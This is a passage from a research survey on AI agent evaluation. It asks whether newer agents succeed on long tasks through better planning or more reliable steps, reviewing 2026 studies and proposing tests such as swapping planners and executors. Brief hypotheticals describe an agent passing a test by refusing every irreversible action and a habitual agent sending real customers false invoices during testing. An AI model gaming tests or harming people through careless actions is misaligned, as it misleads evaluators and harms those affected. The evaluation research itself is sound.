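- The newer agent runs into fewer dead ends. In the invoice example, it spends less time adjusting a template that doesn't contain the fault.
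- It makes early choices that pay off late, such as writing a test that reproduces the wrong total, which takes time and repairs nothing by itself.
- It divides its time and computing budget sensibly, and drops an approach that isn't working.

METR's failure labels are little help here, because they include only ten planning failures across two models.

### Sensible steps to the wrong place

The model had nothing to decide in the running-sum experiments. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly the opposite case, where each step is trivial to carry out and the only difficulty is choosing it. The agents answer questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two entities. To find out where a film's director studied, for example, an agent would follow one link from the film to the director and another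 from the director to the university. Every graph contained at least one path to the right answer.

The researchers kept the model fixed and changed how the agent chose its next link:

- Step-by-step choice takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far and extends each of them.
- Lookahead follows each candidate for two steps, adds up the scores, and takes the link that starts the best path.
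- FLARE, their own method, simulates many paths, scores each path as a whole and uses the results to re-rate the first move. It then makes one move and plans again.

With step-by-step choice, accuracy fell rapidly as questions required more links. Beam search helped only slightly, while accuracy with lookahead fell more slowly. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two agent programs:

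| Questions | Step by step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP (1–2 links) | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| ComplexWebQuestions (usually 2–4 links) | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| GrailQA (varied) | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Lookahead added 6.5 percentage points on WebQSP, the shallower set, and 6.7 on ComplexWebQuestions, the deeper one. It removed 30% of the failures on WebQSP but only 17% on ComplexWebQuestions, so these averages don't show that lookahead matters more on deeper questions. The evidence that its advantage grows with depth comes from sorting the questions by the number of links they require.

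To find out why accuracy fell, Wang and colleagues looked for traps at the first step. A trap is a link that scores well immediately but leads to a part of the graph where the answer is much further away or can't be reached. At least one other link at that step still leads to the answer.

| Result | Step by step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
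| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search took traps more often than step-by-step choice but still answered more questions correctly, so the trap rate alone doesn't determine accuracy. The researchers therefore also fixed the agent's first move. All the strategies performed equally well when that move was a correct link, and all failed when it was a trap. They conclude that short-sighted early commitments are the main cause of the decline on long questions.

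The forced correct start is good evidence that the first choice explains the differences between strategies. It is weaker evidence that the first choice explains the decline on deeper questions, because strategies that perform equally well may all still do worse on those questions. The forced trap adds less evidence, since the researchers chose the traps because they lead away from the answer.

Beam search keeps more paths open, but this doesn't solve the problem because it ranks them by their scores so far and can drop the best path before its advantage appears. Lookahead can similarly miss rewards that lie beyond the steps it evaluates. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that evaluates three steps at a time can miss all five rewards in a 21-step task if every reward lies one step beyond what it evaluates.

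These results qualify the case for execution. An agent that carries out every step perfectly will still fail if it chooses the wrong early steps. The older agent in the invoice example makes this mistake when it starts with the template because the wrong figure appears there.

How an agent chooses actions can also matter as much as which model it uses. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with step-by-step choice in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the Llama agent used a much stronger model.

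However, the study doesn't show that newer agents plan better. Its main tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models. The paper also defines reasoning as picking the action with the best immediate score, whereas a reasoning model can consider later consequences in its chain of thought. On ALFWorld's household tasks, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, almost the same as FLARE's 77.8%. Training may therefore provide much of the benefit of an explicit search. The graph agents could also use the harness to look up exactly where each link led, which most agents can't do. An agent that edits code, for example, has to predict the effects of a change or make the change and run the tests.

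### Planning everything first, or one step at a time

An agent can think ahead without committing to a complete plan, and it can write a complete plan without comparing alternatives. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study described in *The Horizon Gap*, tested only how far ahead an agent commits itself. It compared agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote out all the calls in advance and made a new plan only when a call failed.

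Four models answered about 3,000 questions, three times each. The questions, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees, required several lookups. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, making a full plan and working one step at a time scored within 3 percentage points of each other. Among the exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash did 15 and 17 points better with a full plan on two datasets, while Qwen3-235B did 10 points better one step at a time on another. Both approaches did worse on deeper questions, usually by about the same amount.

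The survey repeats the study's headline claim that full planning needs a half to a third as many tokens as working one step at a time. The saving is mainly in the tokens the model reads. The step-by-step agent had to reread the instructions and tool descriptions before each call, so it read 1.3 to 4.7 times as many tokens as the agent with a full plan. But it wrote fewer tokens for three of the four models. Otani and colleagues say full planning saves written tokens for both of their reasoning models, but their results show this only for GPT-5-mini.

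This is consistent with the lookahead study. Agents that choose one call at a time can still think about where each call leads, and the wording of these questions largely determines which lookups to make and in what order. *The Horizon Gap* treats the result as a challenge to the habit of replanning after every step, but not as proof that advance planning works best in predictable environments. Otani and colleagues also expect step-by-step planning to keep an advantage in exploratory work. An agent that doesn't yet know where the invoice bug is can't usefully list every edit in advance.

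A newer agent that writes longer plans before it acts therefore doesn't necessarily plan better. It may only be working more cheaply.

### One model plans and another executes

A more direct test is to keep the executor the same and change only the plan. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) did this on the bugs in SWE-benchVerified. The executor got no plan, a plan of at most eight steps that it wrote itself, or a plan from a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5. In every case, it had 100 turns to fix the bug.

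In a preliminary check, two models succeeded only about 2 percentage points more often when they planned for themselves. Changing the source of the plan had a much larger effect. Thangarajah and colleagues report that the gains from this change exceeded the losses they had seen when they moved models to an unfamiliar harness, and they conclude that plan quality matters a great deal.

But a stronger model's plan can help the executor for reasons other than better planning. The planner worked in a separate phase before the executor's 100 turns began, and it may have examined the code first. If its plan for the invoice bug names the currency-conversion file and the faulty function, the executor gets the results of an investigation as well as a list of steps. The stronger planner may also know more about the software. An evaluator could reduce this problem by giving every planner the same notes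 on the code and no further access to it.

Other planner-and-executor studies disagree about which role matters more. In Dong, Zhang and colleagues' *PEAR* (2025), a weak planner reduced success more than a weak executor on 84 tasks in areas such as banking and travel booking. But the planner also received the results and could revise its plan, so its role included some recovery from errors. In *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), upgrading either the planner or the executor from 8 to 32 billion parameters brought only small gains in simulated housework, perhaps because each role limits what the other can achieve.

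A good plan also has to suit the model that follows it. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) found that GPT-4.1, acting as the executor on ALFWorld, did better with plans from a specially trained planner than with its own. The training favoured plans that led the executor to succeed in fewer steps. *The Horizon Gap* describes a related system, Plan-and-Act, which trains its planner on feasible plans reconstructed from known solutions. Evaluators comparing two agents' plans should therefore test them with more than one executor, since a newer agent's plans might fail only because an older executor can't follow them.

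An executor may not follow even a suitable plan, as Oota and colleagues found in coding and household tasks. *From Plan to Action* (2026) has a design that could help separate the value of a plan from how closely the agent follows it. It tests coding agents with their default plan, with no plan, with phases removed, added or reordered, and with periodic reminders of the plan. If reminders help an older model but not its successor, the successor is probably better at following plans. If removing the plan lowers only the older model's performance, the successor may be making its own plan.

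### Whether newer models write better plans

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, compared plans from twelve models, including two pairs from successive generations. In one test, a model had to write a complete plan with every tool call before acting. In the other, it saw a partly completed run and had to choose the next one to three actions. Another model judged the answers:

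| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan correct | 19.5% | 74.5% | 55.0% | 71.3% |
| Next actions correct | 57.6% | 77.4% | 69.2% | 80.1% |
| Whole plans with a logic error | 36.4% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Whole plans that broke a constraint | 43.7% | 16.4% | 26.4% | 16.7% |

Newer models clearly write better plans by this measure, and whole plans improved more than next actions in both pairs. The Gemini comparison is probably more informative about recent progress because both of those models reason before they answer, and GPT-4o doesn't.

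A model could write better plans by making fewer mistakes along the way, such as failing to apply a constraint, without improving its strategy or ever comparing one plan with another. Plans are long, and one mistake can spoil a whole plan. If each plan consisted of ten equally difficult decisions, GPT-4o's score would imply that it got 15% of them wrong, and GPT-5's that it got 3% wrong.

The judge also scored these plans without anyone executing them. Oota and colleagues found that such grades hardly predicted success on ALFWorld. Sun and colleagues partly address this with 400 tasks in two working test environments. Refining a model's plans according to the benchmark's criteria improved both the plans and their execution for three models. This is evidence that better plans help a given model, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap in success between GPT-4o and GPT-5 comes from their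 plans, because no single executor carried out both models' plans.

Scores also depend on which tools the models are given. When the researchers added irrelevant tools, GPT-5's score for whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on the affected tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 77.2% to 69.9%. GPT-5 still scored far higher than GPT-4o, which scored 21.4%. The improvement between generations therefore remains when irrelevant tools are added, but its size changes.

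*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) had a model judge how far each failed run on SWE-bench had progressed. More than half of the failures by a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model came from not finding the right file. Two larger models, Nemotron-3 550B and Mistral Medium 3.5, usually found the right file and lines but wrote a faulty repair. In the invoice example, the small model would still be editing the template, while the larger ones would reach the currency conversion and get the rounding wrong.

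Removing the harness's planning feature raised the small model's share of failures at the file-finding stage from 56.3% to 73.8%, partly because the model stopped work too early. Planning support seems to help a weaker model decide where to work. But the comparison is between models of different strength, not successive generations. If successive generations followed the same pattern, models would first have improved at choosing where to work, and later gains would have come more from better repairs.

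### Dropping an approach and dividing the budget

On long tasks, an agent can succeed more often by managing its time better. Suppose it has eight hours and several independent approaches, each of which has a 40% chance of working and takes two hours to test. An agent that never leaves its first approach succeeds 40% of the time. One that moves on whenever a test fails can try four approaches and succeeds 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), even if both agents carry out individual steps equally well. But an agent that gives up on each approach after one hour would never succeed.

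Otani and colleagues measured a simple failure to move on, in which an agent makes exactly the same tool call more than once. The table gives the share of questions on which this happened in a set that combines several questions into one:

| Model | Full plan, revised after failures | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 39.5% |
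| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.9% | 45.5% |

The two reasoning models repeated themselves much more than the others when they worked one step at a time. Reasoning models resisted errors in the running sum, but they evidently don't always drop a failing search. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, got an error, and ran the same search again. With a full plan, it turned to the question's other director and later came back to Schlesinger with a more specific query.

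Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a new plan all the way to the answer encourages the agent to reconsider its strategy. An agent that works one step at a time also makes more decisions, which gives it more chances to repeat itself. Whichever explanation is right, the same model repeated itself far less when the harness prompted it to plan differently. A fall in repeated actions between two model generations, like the one in METR's labels, could therefore reflect a change in planning as well as better recovery.

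Accuracy fell by different amounts when agents repeated calls more often. On these questions, GPT-5-mini repeated calls six times as often when it worked one step at a time as it did with a full plan, but its accuracy was only about one point lower. On another dataset, Gemini 3 Flash repeated calls on 36% of questions one step at a time and on none with a full plan, and its accuracy was 58% one step at a time and 75% with a full plan. The number of repeated calls is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work the agent lost.

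The graph experiments give some evidence about how agents spend computation. With step-by-step choice, a larger token budget made almost no difference, because the agent never used it to examine other routes. As the budget grew, beam search and lookahead improved at first and then levelled off, while FLARE kept improving. FLARE normally has the model shortlist at most eight links at each step, which greatly reduced the number of tokens it needed. It reached 74.9% accuracy with about 21,000 tokens, compared with 75.4% with about 61,000 tokens when the shortlist was removed.

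In that experiment the harness decided how to spend the budget, and the model only proposed and scored routes. An agent with eight hours for a machine-learning experiment has to make those decisions itself, with much less reliable estimates of what each idea will yield. It also has to choose experiments that test early whether an idea is worth pursuing. A short trial on a small sample may contribute nothing to the final result but save six hours of training a model that wouldn't have worked. Success on such a task could rise because the agent runs these trials or because it makes fewer mistakes in its training code. To distinguish the two, an evaluator would need to record which experiments the agent chose, when it stopped each one and what information it had at the time.

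## Designing a behavioural test that separates planning from reliable steps

Better planning and more reliable steps produce different results on some tasks, and an evaluator can use those tasks to tell them apart. Each test gives an older agent and its successor the same tasks, harness, tools and token budget. Four designs are useful: swapping the two agents' plans, varying how far ahead the agent must look to choose well, offering a tempting choice that the agent can't undo, and changing the task midway.

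### Swapping planners and executors

In the crossed test, both models act as planners and as executors. Each planner reads the task and the same notes about the files, then writes a plan in a fixed format with no further access to the files. The evaluator gives each plan, unchanged, to both executors, and the planner takes no further part. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) used a similar procedure for web tasks. Its planner wrote one plan from the goal and the first screenshot, and its executor always took the action it rated most likely, which reduced random variation between runs.

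Suppose the four pairings have these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Old executor | New executor |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 30% | 55% |
| New planner | 36% | 64% |

The successor's total gain is 34 percentage points. The new plans add 6 points with the old executor and 9 with the new one. The new executor adds 25 points with the old plans and 28 with the new ones. On average, planning contributes 7.5 points (22% of the gain) and execution contributes 26.5 (78%). Execution here includes recovery and resistance to self-conditioning, because both belong to the executor.

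Replacing only the old planner with the new one raises success by 6 points, and replacing only the executor raises it by 25. Replacing both raises it by 34, which is 3 points more than the sum of the separate gains. A simple interaction like this could arise because a good plan helps more when the executor finishes more of what it starts. The new planner alone multiplies the old pair's success rate by 1.2, and the new executor alone multiplies it by 1.83. If these effects multiplied together, the new pair would succeed 66% of the time, close to the 64% in the table.

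An interaction can also arise because a model works better with its own plans. Suppose each model does 1.5 points better with its own plan than with an equally good plan from the other model. That would raise the two pairings in which a model executes its own plan (30% and 64%) and produce the whole 3-point interaction. The average gain from planning would still be right, because the advantage would lower the gain in one column and raise it equally in the other. If only one model did better with its own plans, the averages would be wrong too.

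Thangarajah and colleagues used an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as the executor on SWE-bench. It fixed 42.8% of the faults without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, 54.2% to 56.0% with plans from Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.8% with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus is the stronger model, so the researchers suggest that its plans may require reasoning that a small executor can't do. But with 500 tasks, the gap of 2 to 4 points between the Opus and Sonnet plans could easily be chance. Evaluators can check how well plans transfer by adding a third executor that wrote neither set of plans. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) similarly swapped executors, giving Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 5 the same inputs and budgets.

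The planners also need equal information, because a model that explores more can appear better at planning. Thangarajah and colleagues' planners had up to 500 turns in which they could explore the code. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that after agents had explored a website, their revised plans resembled human plans less closely, but the agents completed more of the subgoals. Resemblance to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of whether a plan works.

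If the planner stays involved during the run, its measured contribution also includes recovery from errors. In Dong and colleagues' tests, agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner succeeded about 30% of the time, whether the executor was Gemini 2.0 Flash or the newer 2.5 Flash. The newer executor made little difference, unlike in the invented example, but the planner in these tests stayed involved throughout the run. With GPT-5 planning and GPT-5-mini executing, success rose from 70% to 87% when only the planner could remember earlier steps, which suggests that much of the planner's contribution came from keeping track of the run.

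*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that planning matters most. On websites, increasing the planner's model size raised success by a third more than increasing the executor's by the same proportion. The planner updated its plan at every step after seeing the latest screen, so this result too combines planning with recovery.

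### Varying how far ahead the agent must look

A longer task usually needs more steps, whether the evaluator extends it in depth or in breadth, as Wang and colleagues did in HORIZON. Success can therefore fall with length even if the task requires no more foresight. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) used Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. Each puzzle was a straight corridor with one box and one goal, so the player only had to keep moving in one direction.

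GPT-5 and two other reasoning models did consistently worse when a corridor puzzle took more than 25 moves to solve. Monti and colleagues interpret this as a limit on planning ahead, but they also point out that a small chance of miscounting at each step would compound. If that chance were 2%, a model would solve 60% of 25-step corridors and 13% of 100-step ones. Giving models access to a program that solves the puzzle helped only modestly. Since the program did the planning, this also suggests that the models had trouble describing the corridor correctly.

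The lookahead test instead keeps the number of steps fixed. Every task has 12 steps and a choice between two options at step 2. The wrong option causes a failure at step 3, 6 or 11, depending on the version. In the invoice program, the agent might have to choose between storing amounts in whole cents or tenths of a cent. The next calculation needs the finer unit in the shallow version, while only the final currency conversion needs it in the deep version. The agent can see this in the code from the start and can't change the unit later, so better recovery doesn't help it.

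The table gives invented success rates for an older agent and two possible successors:

| Agent | Failure after 1 step | After 4 steps | After 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| More reliable steps | 84% | 60% | 36% |
| Better planning | 72% | 65% | 57% |

More reliable steps multiply the success rate by 1.2 no matter how many steps pass before a choice has its consequence, although the gain shrinks from 14 percentage points to 6 as that delay grows. Better planning hardly helps when the consequence is immediate, but it nearly doubles the success rate when the consequence comes nine steps later. The evaluator should therefore compare ratios as well as percentage points, and record which option the agent chose.

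In Wang and colleagues' knowledge-graph questions, by contrast, each extra link adds a step, so an evaluator comparing two models can't use them to separate the effect of lookahead from the effect of length.

The test must also keep the number of options fixed. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered in their written reasoning during a board game. The models' average maximum lookahead ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the number of first moves considered. An agent could therefore improve on a planning test by considering more options, without looking further ahead.

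### Offering a tempting choice the agent can't undo

An agent that recovers well can look like a good planner because it fixes its bad choices. To separate recovery from planning, the evaluator offers an early choice that looks best at the time but ruins the task, then runs the task again with a way to undo that choice. In the invoice example, the agent could round all the stored amounts to whole cents, which would make a failing test pass immediately but lose digits that a later step needs. Only the second version of the task has a backup of the amounts.

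*PACE* (2026) similarly contrasts Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can always reverse a move.

Suppose the older agent rounds the amounts in half of its runs and, when there is a backup, repairs 40% of those mistakes. If it makes no other errors, its success rates and those of two possible successors are:

| Agent | No backup | Backup |
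|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 50% | 70% |
| Repairs 80% of these mistakes | 50% | 90% |
| Makes the bad choice in only 25% of runs | 75% | 85% |

Both successors improve when a backup is available, but only the better planner improves without one. As a further check, the evaluator can force both agents to start with the right choice, as Wang and colleagues did in their knowledge-graph tests.

The test also needs tasks where the tempting, irreversible choice is correct. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every irreversible action, without predicting any consequences.

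### Changing the task midway

Halfway through the invoice repair, the evaluator could ask for a different rounding rule, which changes the goal, or shut down the exchange-rate service, which removes a resource. The agent can then repair its plan or make a new one. The right choice depends on how much of the remaining plan relied on what changed.

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a formula for the extent of the damage. If a plan has n steps and R pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through other steps, then breaking a random step forces the agent to recheck an average of

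1 + R/n steps

If 12 steps form a single chain, R is 66 and the average is 6.5. If they form three independent chains of four, R is 18 and the average is 2.5. An evaluator can therefore vary the damage without changing the number of steps.

In Tewari's model, repair is better than replanning when

C_repair + L + σ · D_repair < C_replan + σ · D_replan

C is the effort needed to make the change, L is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one, and D is the number of actions that change. The weight σ is the disruption each changed action causes to people or other agents who relied on the old plan. As damage spreads, repair becomes more burdensome, until replanning is better. If neither is worthwhile, the agent should abandon the goal. Tewari checked the model numerically, not on working agents. The model implies that replanning more often isn't in itself a sign of better planning,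 especially if language models can make new plans easily, because the right choice depends on the damage.

Success rates may not show whether an agent replanned the whole task or repaired part of the plan. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cancelled flights, hotels or attractions in travel plans and compared programs built to respond in different ways. A full replanner that used Gemini fixed 96.0% of the solvable cases with one cancellation, and a repair program fixed 95.7%. But the replanner made 6.6 changes on average and kept 65% of the original plan, while the repair program made one change and kept 93%.

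No single cut-off separates repair from replanning in every field. Tewari cites older work by Fox and colleagues on a delivery-planning problem, in which replanning changed 66.0% of the original plan's first-step actions and repair changed 8.9%. Their measure differs from Yuan and colleagues', but replanning evidently preserves much more of the original plan in some fields than in others. An evaluator can set a baseline by having the model solve the changed task without seeing its old plan, then measuring how much the new plan overlaps with the old one.

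Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, come closest to running this test on frontier models. They made a chosen tool fail and listed every valid way to complete the task. After a temporary failure, the agent only has to try again. After a permanent one, it has to find another route or, in a quarter of the tasks, recognise that none exists and stop. The table shows success when the tool returned an error message:

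| Model | No failure | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted about failures | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted about failures | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% |

A prompt about possible failures removed almost all of the drop in Claude's score from temporary failures, but permanent failures still lowered its score by 37 points. The prompt was therefore mostly enough to get Claude to retry, but finding another route or knowing when to stop remained difficult. Without the prompt, both models succeeded less than 10% of the time when a tool returned a plausible but wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did.

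The agent shouldn't know about the change in advance. In one Adaptability task from *Gaia2* (2026), an agent must arrange a property viewing and update the calendar if a friend suggests another time. The friend's reply changes the situation, but the agent doesn't need a new plan because its instructions already cover that case.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected result if only one thing improved between the older agent and its successor. Two of the tests, supplying a correct plan and healing the history, come from earlier sections. In the healed-history test, both agents start with the same planted errors.

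| Test | Better planning | Fewer errors per step | Better recovery | Less self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap plans | New plans help both executors | New executor helps with both sets of plans | Same as for fewer errors | Same, mainly on long runs |
| Look further ahead, with steps fixed | Success ratio rises with depth | Ratio stays the same | Ratio stays the same if the choice is final | Ratio stays the same |
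| Tempting early choice | Fewer bad choices | No change in choices | More success only if the agent can undo the choice | No change in choices |
| Change the task midway | Largest gain when the old plan is beyond repair | Similar proportional gain with and without the change | Largest gain when a small repair is enough | Gain mainly after repeated failed attempts |
| Supply the plan | Gap between agents closes | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
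| Heal the history | Helps both agents equally | Helps both equally | Helps both equally | Helps the older agent more |

Swapping plans doesn't show whether better execution comes from fewer errors, better recovery or weaker self-conditioning. The undo test provides evidence about recovery, and the healed history provides evidence about self-conditioning. The evaluator still has to count errors per step to find out whether the error rate has fallen.

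Real agents will probably improve in several ways at once, so measuring the size of each effect matters more than finding one column that fits perfectly.

### How the tests can mislead

A model may have memorised the solution. If the invoice bug comes from public code, the planner can write down the published fix from memory, and its score on the crossed test will overstate its planning ability. To prevent this, the evaluator can write new tasks or change a fact so that the known fix no longer works. Renaming files isn't enough if the model can still recognise the bug.

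An agent may also ignore its plan. In Oota and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-26B followed every step of its plan in order in 50% of ALFWorld runs when the plan had four or five steps, but in only 5% when it had six or seven. Suppose new plans would add 12 points if an executor always followed them, but it follows them in only half of its runs. The crossed test would then show a gain of 6 points, half the plans' actual value.

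Researchers can test whether an agent uses its plan by giving it a deliberately wrong one. If telling the agent to edit the wrong file doesn't lower its success, it probably isn't using the plan. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used a sham plan as a control in simulated retail tasks, which helps separate the effect of a plan's content from the effect of having any plan at all. Across four models, a real plan raised success 7.2 points above the sham.

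Agents can also plan at each step. A reasoning model that receives a plan may reconsider it before every action, so some of the 25 to 28 points credited to the new executor could come from planning. The evaluator could require the executor to follow the plan literally, but that would also prevent useful corrections. Turning off the executor's reasoning would remove the written intermediate results that help with execution. It is better to run two versions of the test, one in which the executor must follow the plan literally and one in which it can change the plan. If the new executor's advantage is much larger when it can change the plan, that advantage probably comes partly from planning or recovery during the run.

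Tasks that are too easy or too hard make differences between the agents difficult to detect. If the new executor succeeds 95% of the time with the old plans, better plans can add at most 5 percentage points. If both agents nearly always fail, neither better planning nor better execution will show in the results. A pilot can identify the types and difficulty of tasks where the older agent succeeds about 30% of the time and its successor still fails fairly often. The evaluator should then use new tasks of the same types and difficulty for the main test. Selecting individual tasks that the older agent happened to fail in the pilot would exaggerate the successor's gain.

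### How many runs a 10-point difference needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385 runs per group. The crossed example needs very different numbers for its different effects:

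| Effect | Runs per pairing |
|---|---|
| New executor with old plans, 30% to 55% | 58 |
| New plans with old executor, 30% to 36% | 960 |
| Average effect of new plans, 7.5 points | 320 |
| Interaction, 3 points | 8,000 |

With 60 runs per pairing, an evaluator would probably detect the new executor's effect but miss the effect of the new plans, and could wrongly conclude that planning hadn't improved. Averaging the planning effect over both executors reduces the number of runs needed to 320 per pairing, or 1,280 in total, because all four pairings contribute to the estimate. Measuring the interaction between plans and executors accurately is rarely practical.

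Comparing agents task by task can require fewer runs. If exactly one of the two agents succeeds on 30% of tasks, about 230 tasks are enough to detect a 10-point difference with each agent running each task once. Running 23 tasks ten times each is a poor substitute, since an agent often passes or fails the same task every time. Small comparisons can also be imprecise. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, a Qwen model did 3.4 points better with its own plan than with the fixed one across 59 pairs of runs, but the interval ran from −8.5 to 15.3 points.

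### Which tests frontier agents have taken

Researchers have run the midway-change test on strong recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Zhu and colleagues used tasks that needed only 5 to 15 tool calls when nothing failed, and they removed tools without changing the goal.

The other tests cover less. Wang and colleagues' knowledge-graph tests of lookahead and early traps mainly used older models. Dong and colleagues' planner swaps and Monti and colleagues' corridor tests included GPT-5 but didn't isolate planning. None of these studies runs the full crossed test on a frontier agent and its direct predecessor, or varies lookahead with the number of steps fixed, on tasks that take people many hours.

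Such a study would be expensive. METR's suite has few very long tasks, so an evaluator testing the newest agents would first have to write many more.

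## What each explanation implies about planning inside the model

The four explanations for a longer horizon differ in whether the model has to plan internally, by representing the future, and whether it also has to search, by comparing several courses of action.

### What the model has to compute

A model can make fewer errors per step without representing the future. The running sum requires only the current total and the next number, and GPT-4.1 mini solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi one position at a time. An agent working on the invoice bug also avoids many slips without looking ahead, such as miscopying a function's name. Other slips are harder to avoid without prediction, such as changing one file in a way that breaks another. A lower error rate is therefore compatible with internal planning but isn't evidence of it.

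To recover from an error, an agent must compare the current state with the goal, but it doesn't have to search through alternatives. A thermostat makes this kind of comparison when it turns on the heating in a cold room. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) notes that people describe a thermostat as trying to keep a temperature whether or not anything inside it represents that intention. An agent can recover similarly if it has learned to undo its last edit whenever a test starts to fail. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) looks for an internal signal of this kind by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell at each step whether a run is heading for success or failure. A model could have such a signal without predicting what any particular repair would do. Recoveries that need a new plan, such as giving up on the invoice template, are better evidence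 of planning.

Weaker self-conditioning may only mean that the model bases its next action on different parts of its earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues improved Gemma3-12B's accuracy by showing it only its most recent turns, without changing the model. A model that learns to ignore its old mistakes may be doing something similar internally, which doesn't require it to represent the future.

The strongest behavioural sign of internal planning is an agent making better choices when the consequences are distant. If an agent avoids a tempting but irreversible choice whose damage would appear only nine steps later, something must have connected the choice with the damage. The model may have predicted the damage during the run, or it may have learned in training to avoid choices of that kind.

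### How training can store the results of planning

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks and makes the actions from successful runs more probable. Suppose an agent starts half of its debugging runs by writing a test that reproduces the fault. Those runs succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. If the developer trains the model to imitate only its successful runs, 60% of the examples start with such a test, so the agent will start about 60% of its next runs that way. After ten rounds, the share reaches 98%. Through many attempts, the agent has learned to make an early choice that helps much later in the run, without ever having had to predict that it would help.

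Wang and colleagues, who tested lookahead on knowledge graphs, describe reinforcement learning as offline planning, which stores long-term decisions in the model's parameters, so the agent can't revise its early commitments during a run. That description fits the debugging habit well but is too strong for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write out several courses of action and compare them before it acts. Such a model has learned to plan during the run, in text that people can read.

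Stored habits and run-time planning lead to the same behaviour as long as new tasks resemble the training tasks. Two agents might always reproduce a bug before fixing it, one from habit and the other because it predicts what the test will reveal. An evaluator couldn't tell them apart on hundreds of ordinary bugs. But they could behave differently on a copy of the invoice program whose configuration file connects it to the company's live mail server, so that any test that issues an invoice sends it to a real customer. After both agents read the file, the habitual agent would run its usual test and send customers false invoices, while the planning agent would predict the emails and disconnect the mail server before testing.

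Even this result wouldn't be decisive. If the training tasks included live mail servers, the careful agent might also be acting from habit, and outside evaluators rarely know what the training contained. A habit can also be very general, and an agent that has learned to check for side effects before running anything would pass this test and many others. But to identify side effects in a wide variety of unfamiliar programs, the agent would have to work out what each program will do, so its habit would include prediction.

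Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, observed a model following a habit when planning would have led it to act differently. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, which looks like planning. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Since it left the key alone in 83% of runs, this association influenced its choices but didn't determine them.

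### Two planning abilities that improve differently

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether planning is a single ability. It used ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions divided equally between eight tasks. The questions are about formally defined problems, such as moving packages by plane. Open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with up to 27 billion parameters answered directly, after a chain of thought, or in a harness where they could record their search in files.

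The researchers then fitted several statistical models of the kind that examiners use to score tests. The one with the best balance of fit and simplicity had two abilities:

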